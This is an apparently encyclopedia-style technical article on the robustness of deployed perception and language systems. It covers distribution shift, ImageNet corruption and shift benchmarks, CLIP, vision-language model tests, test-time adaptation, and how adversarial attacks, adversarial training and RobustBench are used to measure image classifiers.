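# Robustness and verification of deployed perception and language systems

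## What does it mean for a deployed system to be robust?

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained system keeps producing acceptable outputs when its inputs differ from the examples its developers trained and tested it on. It matters most for deployed systems, which handle voices, photographs, roads and sentences that nobody selected in advance. Engineers study robustness by altering inputs and counting errors, and for some networks they can also use mathematical proof.

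Much of what deployed perception and language systems do falls into five tasks. A speech recogniser takes an audio recording and returns a transcript. In a dictated prescription, one wrong word, such as "fifty" instead of "fifteen" milligrams, could kill a patient. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. If the pictures are of skin, the dangerous error is to label a melanoma harmless. A self-driving system turns the output of cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration, so an error in perception can make the car drive wrongly. *A.I. Robustness*, a 2024 survey by Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, cites the case of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. A machine translation system takes text in one language and returns it in another. It can drop the "not" from a safety instruction and still produce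 a fluent sentence. A question-answering system takes a question, sometimes with a document to consult, and returns an answer. The dangerous error is a confident false answer, for example about which medicines a person may take together.

### The held-out test

Developers test all five in much the same way. They collect examples, pair each one with a correct output, and split the collection into a training set and a test set. The system learns from the training set, and the developers then count its errors on the test set, which they held back during training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

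The error rate on the test set is a good estimate of the error rate in use if the test examples and those met in later use are independent draws from the same probability distribution $P$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct output. Under this condition, a classifier that errs on 5% of 10,000 test images has, with roughly 95% confidence, a true error rate between 4.6% and 5.4%. Statisticians call the condition the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also call it the "closed-world assumption" and point out that autonomous systems work in an open world.

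The calculation is the same whether or not the assumption holds. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it asked university students to give blood as the healthy comparison group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, since they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and physical activity as well as in the disease. Its score on a held-out test would also have been excellent, because the students would have been in both the training and test data.

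### When the distribution changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a system and those it receives in use. Here $P$ denotes the old distribution and $Q$ the new one. Any joint distribution factorises in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and in each of the three standard kinds of shift, one factor stays fixed while the other changes.

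Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links them to correct outputs does not: $Q(x) \neq P(x)$ while $Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, which for a self-driving car means different brightness and contrast around the same pedestrians. Label shift changes how often each correct answer occurs, but not the distribution of inputs for each answer: $Q(y) \neq P(y)$ while $Q(x \mid y) = P(x \mid y)$. This happens when an image classifier is trained on 1,000 pictures of each of 1,000 categories, but its users photograph some categories far more than others. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this "prior probability shift". In concept shift, the correct answer to the same input changes, so $Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x)$ while $Q(x) = P(x)$. For example,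 Americans use different words for soft drinks in different regions, so a translation that is right for readers in one state may be wrong in another.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Developers can correct for covariate shift by retraining with each old example weighted by $Q(x)/P(x)$. They need only unlabelled inputs from the new setting to estimate this ratio, but it is infinite for any input that can occur in use and could not occur in training. They can correct for label shift by estimating the new class frequencies from the classifier's outputs in use and how often it is known to confuse each class with another, provided that no new class has appeared. For a large concept shift, collecting new labels is usually the best option. Real changes also combine these kinds of shift. A car designed for American roads meets different vehicles, weather and road layouts in Britain.

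No method copes with every conceivable shift. The textbook chapter gives a pathological case in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone, and a previously perfect classifier would get every picture wrong. A claim of robustness therefore has to name the changes it covers. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) define a deployed model as robust if input variations within a specified domain of changes do not push its performance below a permitted tolerance. The tolerance depends on the use, and they would set a much stricter one for a clinical decision aid than for a spam filter.

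For automated vehicles, engineers write down such a domain as the operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for the European market. Its ODD excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, so an error on a rare European sign counts against the system even if the training set has only a few pictures of that sign.

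### Changes to a single input

A shift concerns a whole population of inputs, whereas a perturbation is a change to one input that should leave the correct output the same, such as hiss behind a voice, a spelling mistake in a question or a slightly darker photograph. Many perturbations are accidental, but an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make the system err. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists stop signs that a classifier mistook for speed-limit signs among the well-known cases. Gupta (2026), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, observes that natural drift and deliberate attack differ in intention but break the same i.i.d. assumption. They break it to different degrees, because an adversary searches for a system's weaknesses, while fog occurs whether or not the system is weak against it.

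A threat model defines how far the adversary may go. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any error or a particular one, such as passing off a malicious program as harmless. Capabilities are usually defined by a limit on how much the adversary can change the input. For an original input $x$ and an altered input $x'$, the adversary must keep $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $D$ measures distance. Under the most common measure for images, $\ell_\infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Knowledge ranges from full access to the network's parameters ("white-box") to only being able to submit inputs and read outputs ("black-box"). An attack's success rate means little without these details, and *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing rates across threat models,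 for instance between a trigger planted during training and a printed patch that degrades performance in use.

The size limit is a proxy for the requirement that the correct answer stay the same. Researchers choose tiny changes because people agree that these do not turn one object into another. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, concede that the resulting neighbourhoods are "somewhat arbitrary". Carlini and colleagues accept that such limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a system which fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic threats too. That seems right, but a classifier that withstands every tiny pixel change may still fail when somebody rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the sign.

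### Average error, worst error and proof

Let $f$ be the system and $L(f(x), y)$ the loss, a number for how bad the output $f(x)$ is when $y$ is correct. For a classifier, the loss can be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise; for a transcript, it can be the number of wrong words divided by the length of the reference transcript. Researchers use "robustness" to refer to three different questions.

How large is the average error on a changed distribution $Q$?

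$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

How large is the error if each input suffers the worst change in a set $S(x)$ of allowed versions of it?

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Does a required property of the output hold for every input in a stated set, with no exception?

$$\text{for all } x:\quad \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(f(x))$$

Here $\Phi$ is a condition that picks out the inputs and $\Psi$ a condition that the output must meet.

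Different definitions of robustness can give very different results for the same classifier. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and each image can be altered in 100 ways, such as by small changes of brightness and angle. For 400 of the images, it also labels all 100 altered versions correctly. For the other 600, it gets exactly one altered version wrong. If each image arrives in use with one of its alterations, all equally likely, the average error is $0.6 \times 0.01$, or 0.6%. If an adversary picks the alteration, the error is 60%. The owner could therefore truthfully report either 99.4% or 40% accuracy on altered images. The classifier would fail a test that required the correct label for every allowed version of every image.

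Which figure matters depends on who or what chooses the alteration. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) consider the average too lenient and the worst case often too strict, and propose requiring correct outputs under most alterations instead of all. If the requirement were 99 alterations in 100, the invented classifier would meet it on every image. The worst-case formula still averages over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90%, meaning that 90% of test inputs are still classified correctly under attack, gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

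Random sampling estimates average performance well but other measures of robustness poorly. Suppose a tester tries 20 different alterations of each of the 1,000 images, chosen at random. The chance of hitting the bad alteration is one in five for each flawed image, so the tester should expect to find about 120 of the 600 flawed images and would report a robust accuracy of 88% when the true figure is 40%. Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example: if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. This is also why they study the worst case even when no attacker is expected. If a capable adversary tries hard to make a system fail and cannot, that is good evidence against rare accidents too.

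A deliberate search finds failures much faster than random trials, but finding none does not prove that none exist. One counterexample refutes a claim about every input, but proving the claim by testing requires trying them all. That is possible with 100 alterations per image, but impractical with real pictures. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If each may move by up to four steps in either direction on the usual scale of 256, there are about $9^{150{,}528}$ versions of that one image, a number with more than 143,000 digits. Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." They explain that finding $n$ failing inputs establishes that there are at least $n$, whereas a guarantee of security requires an upper bound on the number.

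Formal verification analyzes the network's arithmetic over the whole set of inputs at once, so it can either prove that the property holds or find a counterexample.

### What a specification leaves open

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as the pair $(\Phi, \Psi)$. For an image $x_0$ with correct label $y_0$, $\Phi$ usually covers every $x$ with $\|x - x_0\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$, and $\Psi$ requires the label $y_0$. The label must be the correct one, because a network that answers "cat" to every picture also has perfectly stable outputs. Such a network would even get a perfect "robustness score" as Ben Braiek and Khomh describe it, which is accuracy on altered inputs divided by accuracy on clean ones. They therefore treat good performance on ordinary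 inputs as a precondition of robustness.

Proving that a classifier labels every dog a dog would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog. Bollig (2026) argues in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if anyone could write one, there would probably be no need for a neural network. Robustness is attractive to verifiers because it avoids this problem. A person has labelled $x_0$, and the specification extends that label to the close neighbours of $x_0$. However, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the set of realistic inputs usually has no precise definition, so specifications commonly approximate it by small regions around the training examples. A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of these regions. Applying the verified results to users' pictures therefore requires assuming again that the verified regions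 and those pictures come from the same distribution, which is the assumption that made the held-out test doubtful.

Testing needs a specification as much as verification does, though a less formal one, because testers must decide what an error is before they can count errors. A classifier makes an error when its output differs from the correct label. Errors are harder to define for a translation system, because a sentence has many good translations and one that differs from the reference may still be correct.

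Authors disagree about what "robustness" covers. Tocchetti and colleagues searched a decade of publications, found 35,800 distinct papers, summarised about 370 of them, and concluded that the notion is ill-defined. The general definition they report is insensitivity to miscalculations of a model's parameters, which covers the numbers inside the network but not its inputs. They distinguish adversarial from natural robustness and treat certified robustness as a special type that comes with a guarantee. They also report that "distribution shift", "out-of-distribution data" and "data outside the training set" are used as overlapping names for one condition. Security specialists define robustness differently. NIST uses the word for the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy, including corruption of the training data and extraction of private records from a finished model. Laws and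 technical standards have their own definitions.

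## How well do image classifiers cope when the pictures change?

Most of the evidence on how image classifiers cope with natural change comes from variants of the ImageNet test set. ImageNet is a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million pictures for training and 50,000 that researchers commonly use for testing. To make a variant, researchers either alter these pictures with software or collect new ones.

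### Corrupting existing pictures

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered the existing pictures to make a test set called ImageNet-C. It has 15 types of corruption: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness changes, contrast changes, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so every picture has 75 altered versions. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), forbids training on any of the 75 because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions that are new to it.

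Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) and its mean over the 15 types (mCE) are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

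Suppose AlexNet mislabels 54%, 64%, 74%, 84% and 94% of foggy pictures as the fog thickens, and a newer network mislabels 34%, 44%, 54%, 64% and 74%. The sums are 370 and 270, so the newer network's corruption error for fog is 270/370, or 73%. If its corruption error for JPEG compression were 83%, its mean corruption error over the two types would be 78%.

A low score can be misleading. Suppose that AlexNet errs on 44% of clean pictures and a newer network on 24%, and that fog, at five levels of severity, adds 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points to both error rates. The newer network does better in fog only because it had a lower error rate on clean pictures. A second measure, relative corruption error, subtracts the clean error rate from every term before dividing, which gives 150/150, or 100%, in this example. Real networks behaved similarly. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, had an mCE of about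 77%, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found "negligible changes in relative corruption robustness" between AlexNet and the ResNet family.

### Collecting new pictures

Software corruptions are easy to generate and leave the correct label known, but they may not resemble the changes that cameras and users produce. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested about the mildest natural change one could design. The researchers repeated the original collection process as closely as they could to build a new test set, ImageNetV2. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of more than one point on the new one. The newest networks therefore lost the least accuracy. This is evidence against the common suspicion that developers had spent years fitting their networks to the old test pictures,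 which should have made the newest networks lose the most.

Other collections differ more from ImageNet. For ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph household objects at home, at odd angles and against varied backgrounds. On the categories the two collections share, networks of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, while ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings of all 1,000. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 natural photographs that its makers kept because a ResNet-50 mislabelled them. Near-zero scores on ImageNet-A therefore partly reflect this selection and are a poor estimate of error on ordinary photographs.

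### Accuracy on the line

On a plot of shifted accuracy against standard accuracy, image classifiers tend to lie close to a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found this for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of tiny pictures in ten categories), satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. The pattern held across network designs, training methods and training lengths, with exceptions that included some synthetic corruptions. Where it holds, a developer can predict shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, and a network that improves on both may be no more robust than its standard accuracy would suggest.

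Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed effective robustness as a measure of what the line does not explain. If $\beta(a)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for standard accuracy $a$, the effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose three ordinary classifiers score 60%, 70% and 80% on the standard test and 45%, 57% and 69% on the shifted one. The line through them is $\beta(a)=1.2a-27$. A new classifier scores 75% and 72%. The line predicts 63%, so its effective robustness is 9 points. Another scores 85% and 75%. That is the best shifted accuracy of all, but it is exactly what the line predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. Its drop of 10 points is also smaller than the 15 points that the weakest classifier lost, which means that a shrinking drop is not enough to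 show effective robustness when the slope is above one. (In practice researchers stretch both axes before fitting, because accuracy cannot pass 100% and the raw points bend near the ends.)

Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 ImageNet models. Most techniques advertised as making networks robust, including training on synthetic corruptions, gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exceptions were some models trained on much larger and more varied image sets.

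### What CLIP changed, and why

CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021, lay well above the line. Its image network and text network learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web to give matching pictures and captions similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled ImageNet pictures. Radford and colleagues compared the largest CLIP model with a ResNet-101 of equal accuracy on ImageNet.

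| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The two models have the same standard accuracy, so the line predicts the same accuracy for both on shifted pictures, and almost all of the 40-point difference on ObjectNet is effective robustness. The ImageNet-A comparison is less fair because that dataset includes only pictures that a ResNet misclassified, and the baseline here is another ResNet.

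CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so researchers disagreed about what caused its gain in robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes separately: the size of the training set, its variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the training objective. They concluded that the variety of the training pictures explained most of the gain and the other factors little or nothing. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) questioned the use of ImageNet alone as the baseline, because it matches the training data of a ResNet but not that of CLIP. They instead predicted accuracy on shifted pictures from accuracy on several standard test sets together, including one that resembles CLIP's training data. Most of CLIP's apparent effective robustness then disappeared.

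The web collection may have helped simply because it contained pictures like those in the test sets. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024) tested this by removing such near matches from a similar collection until it was no closer to the shifted test sets than ImageNet is. A CLIP model that they trained on the remainder kept most of its advantage. In a 2025 follow-up, they removed all drawings, paintings and other renditions, and accuracy on renditions fell a long way. Much of the gain therefore comes from having seen the same general kind of picture, rather than from near-duplicates. This is a problem for anyone who deploys such a model, because its robustness to a given kind of picture depends on training data that the developer may not have published.

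CLIP also remained weak against corruption. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, measured a smaller version at 66.7% on ImageNet, 60.9% on ImageNetV2 and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, but only 25.5% on ImageNet-C. (It scored 74.0% on ImageNet-R, where it has just 200 categories to choose from.)

### Which alterations hurt in 2026

Many newer systems take a picture and a question as input and answer in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of these vision-language models. All were open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the results do not cover the leading commercial systems. The study applied 42 image alterations at three severities each and 7 that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMBench, which mostly tests visual perception, and MMMU-Pro,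 which poses university-level problems. The main comparisons use nine of the models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor guide to how much it lowered the models' scores. On MMBench, severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, whereas mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels as frosted glass would, lowered them by 8.1. Severe JPEG compression reduced the scores of the Qwen models, one of the four families, by only 0.3 points. The most damaging alteration was a severe resampling operation, labelled "upsample", which lowered every model's score by between 26 and 34 points. In 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, a step up in severity did less damage than the step before. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the pattern arises because these models cut a picture into small patches before processing it.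 Alterations that move pixels around spoil the patches, while darkening or compression leaves their layout alone. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by changing the architecture.

Some of the drops are hard to interpret. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1, using the original answer key in both cases. But these alterations can change the correct answer if the question asks which object is on top or what colour the car is. They are then not perturbations in the sense of the previous section, and part of the measured drop may be due to the test.

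Saxena and colleagues also computed an mCE on MMBench, using Gemma-3-12B instead of AlexNet as the baseline. The best model, Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 62.9% (lower is better). This is not comparable with ResNet-50's 77%, because the denominator, the corruptions and the task all differ. Larger models did not always score better within a family either. The 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 scored 92.0%, while the 8-billion version scored 81.2%.

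### Answers that flip behind a steady average

All the scores so far compare two averages. A paired evaluation instead compares the classifier's answers on each picture and its altered version. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, sort the pairs into five groups. The classifier may be right both times, go from right to wrong (a harmful flip), go from wrong to right (a correction), give the same wrong answer twice, or give two different wrong answers. The fall in accuracy is the share of harmful flips minus the share of corrections.

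A classifier's accuracy can stay the same when pictures are altered even though many of its answers change. Suppose it gets 800 of 1,000 clean pictures right. On the altered versions, it could lose 100 of those, gain another 100, and swap one wrong label for another on 40 more. Accuracy would still be 80%, but 240 answers would have changed. Saxena and colleagues observed the same kind of cancellation on a smaller scale. When they evened out the spread of brightness in the MMMU-Pro pictures, 2.7% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.6% from wrong to right, a net loss of 0.1 points. For Qwen3-VL-4B on that benchmark, alterations on average corrected more answers than they spoiled, but this is not a sign of robustness. The model scored 31.5% with clean pictures and about 24% with no picture, so it was probably guessing on many questions, and almost any change can affect whether a guess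 is right.

Confidence can change too, which matters when a system passes its doubtful cases to a person. Wei and colleagues give an example with two pictures, in which the system accepts an answer only if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.8. On the clean versions, the classifier is right about both pictures, with confidence 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so the system accepts A and refers B. On the altered versions, one answer is right with confidence 0.6 and the other is wrong with 0.8. If the right answer is for A, a person now has to check a picture that the system used to handle alone. If the wrong answer is for A, the system now accepts an error where it used to accept a correct answer. The accuracy figures and the counts in the five groups are the same in both cases, so the cases can be distinguished only by matching each picture's full clean record with its altered one.

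Pairing can also help a tester decide which pictures to test physically. Wei and colleagues ran 44 classifiers on software-corrupted pictures and on the same pictures rephotographed from a screen or a print. For each classifier, they took the pictures it had labelled correctly and ranked them by the probability it still gave the correct label under corruption. Retesting the 20% with the lowest probabilities found 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions, compared with 58% and 36% when pictures were ranked by confidence on the clean version. When each picture was given the corruption score of another picture from the same category, the ranking lost most of its predictive power, so the useful information was about the individual picture, not just its category. Under the most extreme print conditions, however, the original ranking did barely better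 than chance.

### Adapting a classifier while it is in use

Test-time adaptation tries to repair a classifier during use, with the unlabelled pictures it receives. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) attributes the damage in CLIP to its embeddings. As corruption gets worse, the embeddings of different pictures become more alike, whether or not the pictures show the same thing, because they record the corruption and less of the object. Across 76 settings of a corrupted 100-category test set, the separation between categories correlated with accuracy at 0.98.

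In *From Inference to Adaptation*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) adapt CLIP to ImageNet-C in batches of 50 pictures. Their method, ORIGIN, first assigns provisional labels to the whole batch together, matching pictures to category names while favouring assignments that give similar pictures categories with similar names. It then adjusts the layers that rescale signals inside the image network so that the network's outputs agree better with those labels. Accuracy was 54.3% at severity 1, then fell to 49.8%, 46.3%, 40.5% and 33.4% at severities 2 to 5. Without adaptation, CLIP scored 24.5% at severity 5. Adaptation raised accuracy under severe Gaussian noise from 11.4% to 21.8%, but slightly lowered it under the brightness change, from 54.4% to 53.9%.

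The weak point is that the classifier learns from its own guesses. When Yu and colleagues took provisional labels from CLIP's ordinary predictions and then adapted to them with a simpler objective, accuracy on the corrupted 100-category set fell from 35.8% to 18.0%. Huang and colleagues saw a worse collapse in a method that normally adjusts CLIP's text prompt afresh for each picture. When they let the adjustments accumulate, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 pictures and ended near 3%. They compared more than 20 methods and found none that was best everywhere. DeYO, which adjusts the same kind of layers as ORIGIN, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.5% to 35.0% but added less than a point on the natural shifts. The best method on natural shifts added nearly six points there and two on ImageNet-C.

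ORIGIN also needs a stream of pictures and access to the network's internals. Customers of closed commercial models do not have that access. Its assignment step gives every category equal total weight, which suits a balanced benchmark better than a phone whose pictures mostly fall into one category.

### What the suites leave out of a deployment

An mCE gives each of 15 corruptions the same weight, but a warehouse camera's pictures never contain snow and may contain motion blur every day. Suppose its classifier errs on 5% of clean pictures and 45% of blurred ones. If 2% of its pictures are blurred, the overall error rate is 5.8%; if 30% are, it is 17%. A suite can provide rough estimates of both error rates, but the share of blurred pictures has to be measured in the warehouse, and it may change if the conveyor belt runs faster.

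Even the error rates may not carry over to deployed systems. ImageNet-C and VLM-RobustBench apply one alteration at a time, whereas a picture taken in poor light is often noisy, blurred and compressed at once, and adding the separate effects does not give the combined effect. A parcel sorter or a skin clinic uses different categories from ImageNet's, and an average over 1,000 categories can hide a complete failure on the one that matters. The suites also include few pictures that belong to none of the categories, such as one of a thumb over the lens, and they do not test alterations that an adversary has chosen to do the most harm.

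Based on accuracy on the line, the owner can expect a classifier with a better standard score to do better in the warehouse too, but can't tell how accurate it will be there without labelled pictures from the warehouse. A few hundred, taken with the installed cameras over several ordinary weeks, would measure error at that site more directly than any ImageNet-C score.

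## How is a classifier's resistance to deliberately altered images measured?

Researchers measure this resistance by searching, within the limits of a threat model, for an altered version of each test image that the classifier mislabels. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly under this attack, and its clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly before any alteration.

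For ImageNet pictures, the usual limit is $\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq 4/255$. A digital photograph stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software rescales to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 4/255 therefore lets the adversary change each number by up to four steps, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. The adversary may change every number in the picture at once, and most people would see no difference. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, researchers usually allow 8/255. Another common measure, $\ell_2$, limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so the adversary can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. If the adversary instead spreads an $\ell_2$ change of 0.5 evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each value moves by about 2.3 steps.

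### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Suppose that a positive total means "dog" and a negative one "cat", that the picture has 150,528 values, and that the average size of a weight is 0.001. To turn a dog into a cat, the adversary lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative weight, each by the full budget $\epsilon$. All the changes then push the score the same way:

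$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \tfrac{4}{255}\times 150{,}528\times 0.001 \approx 2.4$$

Random noise can move every value just as far, but with a coin toss deciding each direction. Most of the pushes then cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, the typical change in the score is

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} = \tfrac{4}{255}\times 0.001\times\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.006$$

A dog image with a score of 1.2 stays within about 0.02 of that score under random noise, but the adversary can lower it to about −1.2. The adversary's advantage over random noise is the square root of the number of inputs, here a factor of 388, so a classifier can classify images correctly despite visible grain and still fail under an invisible alteration.

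### From one gradient step to a search

A neural network is not linear, but in a small enough neighbourhood of any one picture it behaves almost as if it were. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture plays the part of the weights: it gives, for each value, the direction that increases the loss and how fast. In 2015 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

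$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

One large step can miss, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y))\big)$$

The clipping moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) set $\alpha=0.15\epsilon$ for most of its experiments. Over 20 steps of this size, a value can move a total of $3\epsilon$, enough to cross the whole permitted range and turn back.

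A classifier's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust classifiers, using 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, of which one classifier labelled 46 correctly. After a plain PGD attack, it still labelled 29 of the 50 correctly, or 58%. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size reduced this to 27, and a further run with a different loss function reduced it to 26, or 52%. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure, whereas certified accuracy, which the next section explains, is a lower bound.

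### Training on the attacks

The most successful defence uses the same search during training. In adversarial training, the developer looks for network parameters $\theta$ that do well on the worst permitted version of each training picture:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

For each batch of pictures, PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for alterations that increase the current network's loss. An ordinary training update then reduces the loss on the altered pictures. The next batch needs a new attack because the network has changed. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven forward-backward passes instead of one.

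Madry and colleagues formulated the method this way in 2018. Their network correctly labels 44% of CIFAR-10 test pictures under today's standard attack when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255 of its range. A similar network with ordinary training labels none correctly.

### Defences that only looked strong

Many other defences failed under closer testing, as *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past seven defences from one 2018 conference. Two years later, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

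Hidden gradients are a frequent cause of overstated robustness. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel usually does not change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The tester reports that the attack failed, but the network is as fragile as before, and a change that moves a value across a rounding threshold still alters its input. An adversary who knows about the rounding can keep it in the forward pass and ignore it when computing the gradient. Random defences cause a similar problem because the gradient for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next, so the adversary averages the gradient over many draws.

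In each of these failures, the tester ran a ready-made attack without asking how somebody who knew the defence would change it. The RobustBench leaderboard records a recent case involving MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small fluctuations inside an already trained network. Its developers fitted it to the leading CIFAR-10 model, which had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. With the add-on, the model scored 75.28% under the standard attack, apparently a new record. When testers replaced the add-on's awkward gradients with smooth approximations, the figure fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without the add-on. Another defence on the leaderboard scored 71.28% under the standard attack, but 64.20% on images altered to fool the network it was built on. Four published defences near the bottom score less than 1.5%.

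### A standard attack and a public leaderboard

The standard attack is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It combines two self-adjusting versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) with different loss functions, a third attack (FAB) that searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and a fourth (Square Attack) that uses no gradients and tries random square patches of colour. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The tester has no settings to adjust, so a developer cannot accidentally or deliberately weaken the attack by tuning it.

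RobustBench tests published models with AutoAttack and restricts entries to defences that have generally nonzero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop of their own. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often only hamper gradient-based attacks. Croce and colleagues also invite attacks designed for a particular defence, and the leaderboard ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each. In spring 2026 the leading entries were as follows.

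| Pictures and budget | Ordinary network, clean | Ordinary network, attacked | Leading robust network, clean | Leading robust network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
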